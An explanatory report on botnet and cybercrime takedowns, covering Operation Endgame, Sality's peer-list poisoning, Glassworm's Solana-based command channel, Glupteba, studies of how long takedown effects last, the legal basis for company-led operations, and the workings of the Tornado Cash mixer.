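After Emotet, police moved from striking one botnet to repeatedly targeting the whole market that supplies ransomware groups, in a campaign called Operation Endgame. Canada's federal police, the RCMP (2025), say the campaign began in 2022. Its first public action came on 28 and 29 May 2024, according to the German Interior Ministry's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024).

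| Round | Main targets | What the authorities reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several loaders, which install other malware | Over 100 servers and 2,000 domain names; four arrests |
| May 2025 | Several malware groups, with a public search for TrickBot and Qakbot suspects | 37 suspects identified and 20 arrest warrants; 50 servers and 650 domain names in Germany alone |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | 1,025 servers |
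| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC and Amadey | 326 servers and 142 domain names; 15,000 websites cleaned |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC | 235 servers and 257 domain names; 681 websites cleaned |

The 2025 numbers come from heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0* and *Operation Endgame 3* (2025). The rounds are hard to compare because a server can be anything from a disposable relay to the machine that runs a whole service.

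The operators of SocGholish, one of Operation Endgame's targets in June 2026, broke into legitimate websites built with the publishing software WordPress and made them show visitors a pop-up saying their software was out of date. Installing the supposed update added the visitor's computer to the botnet. Palmer (2026) reports in *Operation Endgame Disrupts Malware Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* that police removed the malicious code from 15,000 websites and took down 106 servers and domains.

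Many more sites may have needed cleaning. In the same action, Shadowserver sent national response teams and network owners data on about 1.4 million compromised WordPress sites, according to its *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026). If both numbers count the same kind of infection, the police cleaned about 1% of the sites and left the rest to their owners.

In the June round, the authorities also restricted access to more than €41 million in cryptocurrency and recovered roughly 27 million stolen login credentials, according to *Operation Endgame deals fresh blow to StealC and Amadey malware networks* (Constantinescu, 2026).

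In November, police in nine countries acted against Gootloader, which spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. According to a US estimate cited in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026), Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and caused about $28.8 million in losses.

### What survived the first strike on StealC

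StealC was the only one of these programs that police hit in both 2026 rounds. It is an infostealer, which copies passwords, login data and cryptocurrency wallets from a computer and sends them to whoever controls the malware. The June action disrupted around 50 domain names and nearly 200 command servers used by StealC and Amadey, a loader, according to the security company ESET (2026).

In October, four months after the takedown, StealC's seller was offering a new product called Stadia. *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Stadia can steal credentials and also gives the buyer hidden control of the victim's desktop. Varonis' *StealC Is Back, and This Time It's a RAT* (2026) found that parts of Stadia match StealC's code byte for byte.

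StealC was also running again on new servers. ESET explains that customers who rent StealC and Amadey often run their own servers and generate or request their own copies of the malware. Seizing every known server therefore interrupts the customers' business, but they can still rent replacements.

German investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting provider (one that ignores complaints about its customers). Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that the FBI had seized Virtualine in October. The head of the BKA's cybercrime department argued that criminals who rebuild after a police action leave new leads for investigators. These criminals did leave new leads, but the November action led to no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures.

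Police began acting on those leads before November. Martin describes the more than 100 StealC servers as dismantled that week, but the Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) says officers had been watching continuously for new StealC servers since June and that 102 were now offline, 80 of them through Dutch action. This wording suggests that 102 is the total over five months. If so, the police had moved from occasional raids to something closer to the daily work of the Conficker volunteers, except that StealC's seller was still improving the product.

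### Four botnets of household devices

In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the botnets had compromised more than three million routers, web cameras and similar devices. Their operators used these devices to flood targets with traffic, often demanding payment to stop. Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands.

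American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers under warrants, while police in Canada and Germany took action against suspected operators. The news site Krebs on Security (2026) had already identified a 22-year-old Canadian as an alleged core operator of Kimwolf. Its sources said the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany.

This operation acted against both the command channel and the people who used it, which the Emotet takeover had only partly done. The US authorities said it was meant to prevent further infections and to limit or eliminate the botnets' ability to attack, but seizing a server does not repair the flaw that let the malware onto a camera.

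Kimwolf grew quickly because it could reach devices behind a home network's protection. On 2 January, the security company Synthient published the flaw Kimwolf was using, which slowed its spread somewhat. Since then, several other botnets have copied Kimwolf's methods and competed for the same vulnerable devices. Arresting one botnet's operators may therefore free up devices for its rivals.

### How long the effects last

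*Marked for Disruption* measured the aftermath of earlier takedowns, in which police and security companies targeted three malware operations in late 2015: Dridex, Dorkbot and the pair Dyre and Upatre. It used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year. All three operations had faced more than a server shutdown. In the Dridex case, for example, police had arrested an operator and run a campaign to disinfect victims' computers. The researchers found that the operations still moved their activity elsewhere or carried on despite the takedowns.

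The most detailed measurements concern booters, websites that sell traffic-flooding attacks. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized 13 more domains. *Assessing the Aftermath* compares four sets of attack records from before and after these seizures. Two sets come from decoy machines that attackers try to misuse, one from the security company NETSCOUT and one from the booters' own published counts.

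The researchers fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks, allowing for trends and seasons. In such a model, a coefficient *b* means the event multiplied the number of attacks by e^*b*. For example, a coefficient of −0.499 means a fall of about 39%, because e^(−0.499) ≈ 0.61. Attacks tend to fall around Christmas, so for comparison the researchers estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

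| Attack records | Change after the December 2022 seizures | Change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AmpPot (decoys) | −43% | No significant change |
| Hopscotch (decoys) | −39% | −37% |
| NETSCOUT | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own counts | −13% | No significant change |

The first three rows cover the type of attack that booters most commonly use. All four sets of records show a significant fall after the seizures, but two of them show a fall about as large a year earlier, when there were no seizures. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks, and the May seizures had no clear effect on them.

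The seizures did more damage to the individual businesses. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never returned, and some of their owners tried to sell their code or find freelance work. The others typically returned in a day, but their new sites drew 80 to 90% less traffic than their old ones. All the booters seized in May came back, in a median of two days. The researchers suggest that the first wave may have driven out only the less committed operators. Demand for attacks persisted, and new booters probably took over much of the trade.

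Operation Endgame differs from the booter seizures in its targets and pace, so the six-week figure may not apply to it. Emotet was gone for almost ten months, perhaps because police cut off its access to infected machines as well as seizing its servers, and a botnet has to reinfect machines one at a time. A booter mostly needs a website and customers, so it can reopen much faster.

Discouraging customers may reduce attacks for longer than closing booter sites, which sell denial-of-service attacks. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

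## Sality: dismantling a botnet that had no central server

Sality was a peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected machines passed instructions to one another. It had no central server, so police could not take it over by seizing servers, as they had with Emotet. It ran from 2003 until 31 August 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike, working with American and European authorities, replaced the machines' records of one another with the addresses of sinkholes. This cut the operator off from more than 15,000 computers. The malware is still on them, and the authorities have announced no arrests.

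### What the operator used it for

Sality began as a virus that infected program files and spread when people copied those files between computers. Its peer-to-peer design came later. An undated CrowdStrike profile of the group behind Sality describes at least three peer-to-peer versions since 2008. The profile also reports that the botnet grew significantly from the summer of 2017, when it began using EternalBlue, a method of breaking into unpatched Windows computers.

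The malware did little except maintain the infection and download other programs, called payloads. Over the years these sent spam, stole passwords and relayed other people's traffic. In 2017 the operator turned to cryptocurrency, and for roughly the last eight years the main payload was EggJagger, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. EggJagger monitors the clipboard, where a computer keeps whatever the user last copied. When a victim copies a cryptocurrency wallet address, EggJagger can replace it with the attacker's, and the payment goes to the attacker if the victim doesn't notice.

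CrowdStrike also attributes three traffic-flooding attacks to Sality. Underhill (2026), in *CrowdStrike Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than 20 Years*, lists the targets as an Arabic-language financial forum, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange and a Ukrainian forum. The attack on the Ukrainian forum came on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion.

### How large it was

Reports of the takedown used several figures that measure different things.

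| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 million | Infected machines the operator could reach at the botnet's peak |
| More than 11 million | IP addresses linked to the botnet over its lifetime |
| More than 15,000 | Machines receiving payloads just before the disruption |
| At least $150,000 | Cryptocurrency stolen through EggJagger alone |

The first two come from Europol, the EU's police cooperation agency, whose statement appears in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). The other two come from CrowdStrike. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) describes the 11 million as infected devices, but one computer can appear under many addresses, as happened in the Conficker counts.

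Sality had already shrunk from a million machines to fifteen thousand, a loss of 98.5%, before anyone dismantled it. Presumably people had cleaned or replaced their computers.

The final count of 15,000 infected machines may have been too low. Smith, in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*, says that by 4 September CrowdStrike's own report described more than 33,000, possibly because more machines contacted the sinkholes in the days after the operation. Other reports kept the lower figure.

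### How the machines found one another

Each infected machine kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could contact directly over the internet. Most home and office computers sit behind a firewall or router that blocks unexpected connections from outside, so infected ones could not be super peers and had to contact one to receive instructions. About every 40 minutes, each machine checked whether the super peers on its list were still responding (CrowdStrike, *Inside the Sality Botnet Disruption Operation*, 2026).

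This arrangement could survive the loss of most of its super peers. If each machine had 20 super peers on its list and the authorities shut down 90% of all super peers at random, about 12% of machines (0.9²⁰) would lose all 20. The operator could still reach the other 88% through the super peers that remained. The super peers were also victims' computers in many countries, so shutting them down would have meant dealing with many owners and internet providers.

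Europol says it had been helping national police forces find and take down parts of Sality's infrastructure since 2017, but that removing individual parts does not necessarily bring down the wider network.

### How the defenders isolated them

The operation in August 2026 left the victims' computers running and changed the lists instead. In outline, it worked like this:

1. CrowdStrike set up sinkholes that joined the network as super peers. The sinkholes used against Conficker had instead relied on domain names.
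2. By manipulating the protocol (the rules for exchanging messages) that maintained the lists, it made infected machines drop genuine super peers and add the sinkholes.
3. Machines behind firewalls, which the defenders could not contact first, became isolated as they contacted the sinkholes during their regular checks.
4. The authorities took down web addresses from which infected machines could download payloads.

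The last step mattered because, until the false entries had spread, some machines could still have received an instruction to download a new program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that American agencies seized domain names in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others hosted in Europe.

Two versions of Sality, 3 and 4, were running at the time. They shared the same code and operator but used incompatible protocols and different cryptographic keys, according to CrowdStrike findings quoted in *Sality's Peer List, Turned Against It* (Beardslee, 2026). The defenders therefore had to isolate two separate networks. CrowdStrike researcher Tillmann Werner told Reuters that the operation was the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out.

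### Two weaknesses in the design

The first weakness was that Sality did not verify the identity of peers. Any publicly reachable machine that completed the protocol's opening exchange could join the network and appear on other machines' peer lists. The cryptographic keys suggest that Sality, like Conficker, rejected instructions that did not come from its operator. But the defenders only needed to get between the infected machines and the operator, and the lack of peer checks let them do that.

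The second was that the operator could not update the protocol on machines that were already infected. The operator did release new versions over the years, but versions 3 and 4 could not communicate with each other, so a new version created a second network and left the old one with its flaws. A new payload might in principle have installed a repaired version of Sality, but no payload could reach a machine once it was isolated.

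Kelihos, another peer-to-peer botnet, shows why updates matter during a takeover. When Werner and other researchers were taking over one version of it in 2012, they worried that the operator would send an update to the machines they had not yet captured. According to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, this could have let part of the botnet survive. The researchers saw the operator respond several times, but none of the responses worked.

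If nobody can update a program, its flaws last as long as the program does, and defenders can spend years studying them without worrying that a patch will make their work useless. The same is true of immutable smart contracts, although a particular contract may not contain a flaw that would help the authorities.

### What is still running

The isolated machines can no longer receive instructions or new payloads, but the programs already on them remain active. EggJagger probably continues to replace wallet addresses, since it needs no new instructions. Beardslee points out that infected machines can also keep infecting files, including those on USB drives and shared folders. Sality can therefore still spread to new computers without its operator.

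Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to identify the infected machines and warn their owners. Conficker's history suggests this will be slow. If Sality infections fell by about 37% a year, as Conficker infections did in the typical country, about 9,500 of the 15,000 machines would still be infected in September 2027.

Changing a list inside Sality was less likely to damage a victim's computer than running a removal program, as police did with Emotet, but it raised the same problem of consent. In its announcement, the Justice Department mentioned the domain seizures but did not say whether a court had approved the changes to the lists. Nobody appears to have challenged the changes, so their legality remains untested.

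CrowdStrike says the operator cannot recover the botnet. This is plausible for the machines CrowdStrike isolated, since they no longer have any genuine peers, but the operator could still infect other machines with a new version. Beardslee also warns that the isolation may not last if the operator sets up replacement infrastructure.

There is little public evidence on whether the Sality takedown has lasted. By late November 2026, Shadowserver had listed no follow-up on Sality among its botnet reports, although it had published a report on the November round of Operation Endgame. No new Sality campaign has come to light, but three months is a short time, given that Emotet was gone for almost ten months before it returned.

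### Kelihos and GameOver Zeus

Defenders had used peer-list manipulation, often called peer-list poisoning, long before 2026. The best available evidence on how long its effects last comes from its use against Kelihos.

Kelihos appeared in December 2010, three months after researchers had neutralised an earlier peer-to-peer botnet called Waledac. In September 2011 Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky took over a version with an estimated 40,000 machines. In March 2012 a group that included CrowdStrike and Kaspersky took control of a newer version, which Seifert (2012), in *Kelihos.B/Hlux.B botnet takedown*, put at over 129,000 machines. According to Sophos, the researchers added fake entries to the peer lists, and these spread from machine to machine until they had replaced all the real entries.

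CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* says the operator rebuilt the botnet in a more robust form after each takeover. The fifth version ran from the summer of 2013 until April 2017, when the US Justice Department and CrowdStrike poisoned its peer lists as well. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* reports that its machines could then communicate only with a law enforcement sinkhole.

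There was no sixth version. The technique had not changed much, but this time Spanish police had also arrested the operator, Peter Levashov, in Barcelona. One case cannot prove that the arrest prevented a sixth version, but that explanation is consistent with the earlier takeovers, which freed the infected machines but left the operator able to start again.

GameOver Zeus is closer to Sality because its operator is also thought to be in Russia. It stole online banking details and installed CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program. The FBI estimated it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses. Infected machines that lost contact with their peers fell back on generated domain names like Conficker's.

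In late May 2014 the FBI, foreign police and security companies acted against both channels at once. They poisoned the peer lists and blocked or redirected the generated domain names. American prosecutors had obtained civil and criminal court orders allowing them to redirect the infected machines to substitute servers, so the operation had a clearer public legal basis than the one against Sality. The prosecutors also unsealed an indictment against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian they accused of running the botnet.

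The original network did not recover, but by July researchers had found a new version of the malware that used generated domain names instead of the peer-to-peer system. Its network was much smaller than the original. Many of the old machines were still infected late that year, when the Delft researchers compared them with machines that had Conficker.

In February 2015 the United States offered $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's arrest. Finextra's *Europol shuts down banking botnet* reported the reward alongside the takedown of another botnet. Nobody has arrested Bogachev. The indictment named the alleged operator and made travel risky for him, but it had little effect on the infected machines, which the poisoning had already removed from his control.

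### The operator and the 23 years

The authorities have not publicly identified Sality's operator or announced any charges. CrowdStrike believes the group works from Bashkortostan, a Russian republic near the border with Kazakhstan. Investigators may know more than they have published, because Underhill received details about the alleged operator at a CrowdStrike conference after agreeing not to report them.

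Knowing the operator's name might not lead to an arrest, because Russia does not extradite its citizens and attempts at cooperation have a poor record. Around 2010, American agents shared intelligence with Russian and Ukrainian counterparts and planned a large joint operation against cybercriminals, but it failed (MIT Technology Review, *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation*, 2021). CrowdStrike said after the Sality takedown that it would "impose costs that make the enterprise untenable", but the operator's only known loss so far is a small and ageing botnet.

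Technical difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why Sality lasted so long. Werner's description of the work and the failure of piecemeal removals from 2017 onwards do suggest that it was hard to stop. But defenders had been poisoning peer lists since at least 2012, 14 years before this operation, and they took over Kelihos repeatedly while Sality, which was far larger at its peak, kept running.

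Sality was probably also a low priority, partly because the sums involved were small. EggJagger's known takings averaged roughly $19,000 a year, which CrowdStrike thought was enough to support one criminal with few expenses. A single Emotet infection cost one North Carolina school district more than nine times EggJagger's known total. Few specialists could do this kind of work, so it made sense for investigators to pursue GameOver Zeus and the botnets that supplied ransomware groups first.

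This reasoning is flawed because it is based on what the operator chose to do. The same network could have delivered ransomware as easily as EggJagger. David Watson, a director at Shadowserver, called Sality "quite old-school" but said its infected machines could still give attackers a foothold inside organisations. The $150,000 also excludes whatever the operator earned from other payloads, including everything before EggJagger. For most of Sality's 23 years, the operator's limited aims did more than enforcement to limit the damage.

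## Glassworm: a botnet that took instructions from a blockchain

Glassworm was a botnet of software developers' computers. Its operators posted the address of their current server on Solana, a public blockchain, where nobody could delete it. On 26 May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut the infected machines off from the operators, although some commentators had concluded that the botnet could not be stopped. About two weeks later, researchers found new malware that worked in much the same way but took its instructions from a different Solana wallet.

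### Why nobody can delete the message

The sender of a Solana transaction can attach a short note, called a memo. No organisation can change the transaction afterwards, whereas a registry can redirect a domain name. Every copy of the ledger keeps the memo, so if one copy went offline, infected machines could read the memo from another.

Each copy of Glassworm contained the address of a Solana wallet. It looked up the wallet's recent transactions, read the latest memo and contacted the server named there. Security researchers call this a dead drop, after the hiding places where spies leave messages. The operators could move to a new server just by posting another memo. Edwards (2026), in *GlassWASM*, a report from the security company Socket, cites a count of about 50 such updates.

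The blockchain memos cannot be taken down, but each one holds only a server's address. Once that server is gone, the memo is useless, and the operators need to post a new one that the machines will read. Defenders could therefore attack both the server and the operators' ability to announce a replacement. Truesec's *GlassWorm* said this command channel "cannot be taken down", and iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* recalls earlier reports to the same effect. That is true of the memos but not of the servers they point to.

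Narrower efforts had already failed. Koi Security, which exposed Glassworm in October 2025, saw the same wallet used to announce a new server on 22 November, and malicious software began appearing again within days. The marketplaces removed the software, but this left the wallet in place.

### How it spread through developers' tools

The malware mostly arrived in extensions, which are add-ons for code editors. Many came from Open VSX, a public catalogue for several editors related to Microsoft's VS Code. According to Truesec, attackers compromised seven Open VSX extensions on 17 October 2025, with 35,800 downloads between them. The attackers hid the malicious code in characters that editors do not display.

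Glassworm stole cryptocurrency and the logins developers use to publish software. The logins helped it spread because its operators could publish malware under a trusted developer's name. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* reports that the operators used stolen logins to insert malicious code into more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

The operators also learned to wait before making extensions malicious. SecurityWeek reported that on 30 January 2026 an attacker released malicious updates to four established extensions with over 22,000 downloads. In April, The Hacker News (2026) described 73 copies of legitimate extensions. Socket had confirmed only six as malicious, while the others appeared harmless but could turn malicious in a later update.

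It is unclear how many computers Glassworm infected. Koi Security put the number of victims at over 45,000 after two waves. But the head of security at the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, said the attackers had used bots to inflate download counts, according to Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions*. CrowdStrike gave no figure for infected machines when it announced the takedown.

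### Four channels at once

By 2026 Glassworm had four command channels. Three directed infected machines to servers, and the fourth was the servers themselves.

| Channel | What infected machines found there | Who could remove it | What is public about the disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | A server's address, in a memo | Nobody | A "takeover" of several wallets, by an undisclosed method |
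| BitTorrent | Configuration data | No single organisation | Apparently an "eclipse attack"; CrowdStrike declined to give details |
| Google Calendar | Part of a server's web address, in the titles of events | Google | That it happened, but not how |
| Rented servers | The malware to install | The hosting companies | That it happened, but not how |

BitTorrent is a file-sharing network whose directory is spread across its users' computers. In an eclipse attack, someone surrounds part of such a network with computers they control, so that lookups no longer reach the genuine computers. CrowdStrike later used a similar method against Sality.

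The three partners acted against all four channels at 14:00 UTC on 26 May. They did so simultaneously because, according to CrowdStrike, the operators could have used any channel left open to quickly rebuild the rest. If the hosting companies had closed only the servers, for example, the operators could have rented new ones and announced them on Solana, in the calendar or through BitTorrent.

According to CrowdStrike, infected machines can no longer receive instructions or new malware, and they all now contact a server that CrowdStrike runs. The company published the server's address so that organisations could search their network records for infections.

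The memos are still on Solana, so the partners must have cut the link between the memos and a server the operators control. They may have done this through the wallet takeover, because anyone able to post from the operators' wallets could post the address of a defender's server, and the infected machines would connect to it. iTnews asked whether the takeover had involved capturing the wallets' private keys, the secret codes needed to sign transactions, but did not report an answer. CrowdStrike did not explain in its announcement what prevents the operators from posting another address that the infected machines would accept, so outsiders cannot judge how long the cut will last.

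The strike left the malware on the infected computers, and the operators kept any logins they had already stolen. They could keep using those logins to publish malicious code until the developers changed them.

CrowdStrike thinks the operators are probably in Russia, because the malware shuts down on computers set up for Russia and several neighbouring countries, and its code contains comments in Russian. CrowdStrike acknowledges that neither clue is proof. It named no suspects and reported no arrests in its announcement.

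### GlassWASM and the October extensions

On 9 and 10 June 2026, someone using a days-old account uploaded two malicious extensions to Open VSX. They were copies of an editor theme and a debugging tool whose authors had not updated them for years. Socket called the malware GlassWASM because its author had compiled it to WebAssembly, a binary format that many malware scanners do not inspect.

GlassWASM read a server's name from Solana memos, as Glassworm had. Open VSX removed both extensions soon after Socket reported them. Socket tested the server two days after the upload and found that it was not supplying further malware, so the attacker's intent is unknown.

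Edwards attributes GlassWASM to Glassworm's developer with "medium confidence". Both programs used Solana in the same way, began each memo with the message's length, decrypted their code only while running and spread through Open VSX, but GlassWASM used a different programming language, wallet and server. The report's conclusion is more cautious than its summary, and describes GlassWASM as associated with Glassworm or derived from its methods.

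The shared methods are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers had been publishing descriptions of Glassworm for eight months and another criminal could have copied it. A reused wallet would be a stronger link, but GlassWASM has no comparable link. Checkmarx, another security company, linked a group of 13 malicious extensions to Glassworm this way, because one of them used a wallet from earlier Glassworm campaigns.

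Whoever made GlassWASM probably started work before the takedown, which makes it harder to call GlassWASM a comeback. The earliest memo in its blockchain wallet is from 23 May, three days before the takedown, and someone posted the same server name again on 4 June. If Glassworm's developer made GlassWASM, the takedown either missed this wallet or came before any infected machine was using it.

GlassWASM is consistent with CrowdStrike's claim about the machines it cut off. Those machines look for memos in the old wallets, so a memo in a new wallet does not reach them. The attacker has to infect computers again, one developer at a time. Sality's operator could not update the part of the program that CrowdStrike exploited, but Glassworm's operators had already rewritten their program in several programming languages, so isolating the existing machines was less likely to end the campaign.

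Similar attacks continued into the autumn. On 2 October, Boychenko (2026) reported in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* that two more malicious themes had been found in a group that Socket links to Glassworm. The group had thousands of installs across Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace. The takedown may still be effective for the machines infected before May, but similar attacks on developers had resumed within about two weeks.

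### Glupteba: the same idea on Bitcoin

An earlier botnet, Glupteba, also stored server addresses on a blockchain. It had infected about a million Windows computers by 2021. When its usual servers stopped responding, infected machines searched the Bitcoin blockchain for transactions from certain addresses and decoded the name of a new server from them.

In December 2021 Google sued two Russians it accused of running Glupteba, along with 15 unnamed defendants, in federal court in New York. The court quickly granted a temporary restraining order, and Google worked with hosting companies to take down servers. Google also closed accounts the operators used on its services.

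The two named defendants hired an American lawyer and contested the suit, which is unusual in a botnet case. During settlement talks they offered Google the private keys to the Bitcoin addresses in return for $1 million each and their legal fees. Google refused. In November 2022 the judge found that the defendants had tried to mislead the court, entered judgment against them, and ordered them and their lawyer to pay Google's legal costs.

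Google reported that the number of infected machines fell by 78%. But the security company Nozomi Networks found that a new Glupteba campaign began in June 2022, six months after the takedown, and again used Bitcoin transactions to supply server names. Google's lawsuit produced a judgment that survived a challenge in court, but Google never obtained the keys to the botnet's Bitcoin wallets. The Glassworm partners appear to have gained some control over Glassworm's wallets, but they have published no court ruling supporting their actions.

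### How often takedowns miss something

Defenders can take down only the parts of a botnet they have found. In 2013, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Beheading Hydras*, tried to measure what takedowns had missed. They built a tool called rza, which works as follows:

1. It starts with the domain names that a takedown targeted.
2. It searches historical records for the servers those names pointed to in the week before the takedown, and then for every other name that pointed to the same servers.
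3. It removes very popular websites, then picks out the names that known malware had contacted and those with a poor reputation.
4. It runs samples of the malware while making the servers seem unavailable, to see what the malware tries next.

The researchers then compared how often computers looked up each group of names:

ratio = median daily lookups of the names rza found ÷ median daily lookups of the names in the takedown

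A ratio well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed busy parts of the botnet. They applied this to three takedowns led by Microsoft.

| Takedown | Ratio for names that known malware had contacted | Ratio for names with a poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The third takedown was the least complete. The Nitol botnet and other malware used subdomains of 3322.org. Microsoft took control of the domain and redirected the subdomains it considered malicious. But much of the malware on the same servers used domain names outside 3322.org, which the takedown could not reach. Microsoft's side also provided a reliable lookup service for the subdomains it had not redirected, some of which were probably malicious.

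The poor-reputation column probably overstates how much the takedowns missed. A suspicious name on a shared server may belong to another criminal or to someone harmless, and the researchers had no definitive list to check against.

The researchers considered the Kelihos takedown largely successful, but thought the botnet's peer-to-peer backup may have helped it return.

In 2013, Nadji and colleagues examined 45 active botnets and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by taking over domain names alone. Seventeen of those 42 had a fixed list of reserve names, and the other 25 had no backup. Only the remaining three botnets used generated names or a peer-to-peer network. Glassworm had three ways of finding a new server, none of which needed a domain registry, so defenders could not have stopped it by taking over domain names alone.

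### What companies may do without a court

Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike, Google Take Down Glassworm Botnet* calls the operation an "industry effort". CrowdStrike mentions "law enforcement authority", but its announcement names no agency, warrant or court order. It also praises strikes that work "without requiring years of judicial process".

Parts of the operation probably did not need court approval. Google can remove calendar events that break its terms of service, and a hosting company can close a criminal customer's account. CrowdStrike can run a sinkhole, as volunteers have done for years.

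CrowdStrike's legal position would be weaker if it sent commands to other people's computers. SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* says that CrowdStrike "instructed" the infected machines to contact its server, while CrowdStrike says only that they now do so. The main American computer-crime law forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. It exempts authorised work by law enforcement agencies but has no general exemption for well-meaning companies. The wallet takeover raises a similar question, which is hard to answer while the method is secret.

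The best argument for letting companies lead is that they run the services involved and can act quickly. Glassworm's operators changed their code every few months and were probably beyond the reach of an American court. But courts can also act quickly. Google got its first order against Glupteba within days, and the long part of the case came after the takedown.

A court order does not guarantee close scrutiny, either. Nadji and colleagues found that the orders for all three Microsoft takedowns were initially sealed, so the public could not read them. In the Zeus case, Microsoft began redirecting names before the date in the order and disrupted another organisation's sinkhole. The 3322.org order also covered names "later determined to be associated with malware activity", which they thought removed the protection an order is supposed to provide.

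Mistakes by companies can affect many bystanders. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained an order over domain names belonging to No-IP, which provides web addresses for home servers and cameras, because criminals were using some of the domains. Many of No-IP's legitimate customers lost service too, and Microsoft returned the domains within days.

Nadji and colleagues proposed sending takedown requests to independent arbitrators, as already happens with trademark disputes over domain names. The trademark system handled more than 2,500 cases in its first year, more cheaply and quickly than courts. Arbitrators could review which domain names a company wants to seize, but their power would come from the contracts that bind registries and registrars, and no such contract covers a Solana wallet.

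## Tornado Cash: sanctions on a program nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash is a mixer whose core contracts on Ethereum cannot be changed. It does its mixing on the blockchain itself, so there is no server to seize, unlike Glassworm, whose messages on Solana led to rented servers that hosting companies could close. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. The contracts kept running, but weekly deposits fell by about three-quarters as websites, exchanges and other businesses stopped serving its users. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, four months after an appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its powers.

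### One deposit and one withdrawal

Each Tornado Cash pool accepts deposits of a single size. The four Ether pools on Ethereum take 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 Ether. If users could deposit any amount, someone who put in 3.7 Ether and later took out 3.7 Ether would be easy to spot.

Suppose Maria's employer pays her in Ether. Her colleagues know her address, so they can see everything she spends from it. She wants to move 1 Ether to an address they don't know.

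1. Maria's software picks a long random number, her secret note. It runs the note through a hash function, which turns it into a scrambled value from which nobody can work out the original.
2. She sends exactly 1 Ether to the pool, along with the scrambled value. The contract adds the value to a public list of deposits.
3. Some weeks later, her software produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows the contract that she knows the note behind one of the deposits on the list, and that nobody has withdrawn that deposit yet, without revealing which deposit it is.
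4. She gives the proof and her new address to a relayer, a third party who submits withdrawals for a fee.
5. The contract checks the proof and pays out the 1 Ether. The relayer gets 0.02 Ether and Maria's new address gets 0.98.

The amounts follow an example in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025). Maria needs the relayer because Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, and her new address has no Ether to pay it. If she sent Ether there from her old address, the transfer would link the two. The relayer cannot keep her money because the contract pays only the address she chose.

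As with any mixer, Maria's privacy depends on how many other people use the pool. She weakens it if she withdraws within minutes or sends the money back to an address her colleagues know.

### The parts that people still controlled

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers launched Tornado Cash in 2019 and could at first change its pools. In 2020, according to Willett, they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants and made at least 20 contracts immutable, including the pools.

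People still controlled much of what surrounded the pools. Most users relied on a website, tornado.cash, which its operators could close. A registry of relayers ran on a contract that could be changed. Holders of a token called TORN formed a DAO and could vote on new features, but only after locking their tokens in a voting contract, which most never did. Those who did received the fees that the registry took on most relayed withdrawals.

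*Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), describes how an attacker gained complete control of the DAO's voting in May 2023. TORN's price fell 40% before the attacker gave up control. Even while controlling the vote, the attacker could not have changed the pools.

### The designation of August 2022

On 8 August 2022, Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, along with its website, 37 of its contracts and a donation address. U.S. Treasury (2022) said the mixer had been "used to launder more than $7 billion" since 2019, including over $455 million that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, had stolen in March 2022. Treasury also cited $96 million from a theft in June and $7.8 million from another in August.

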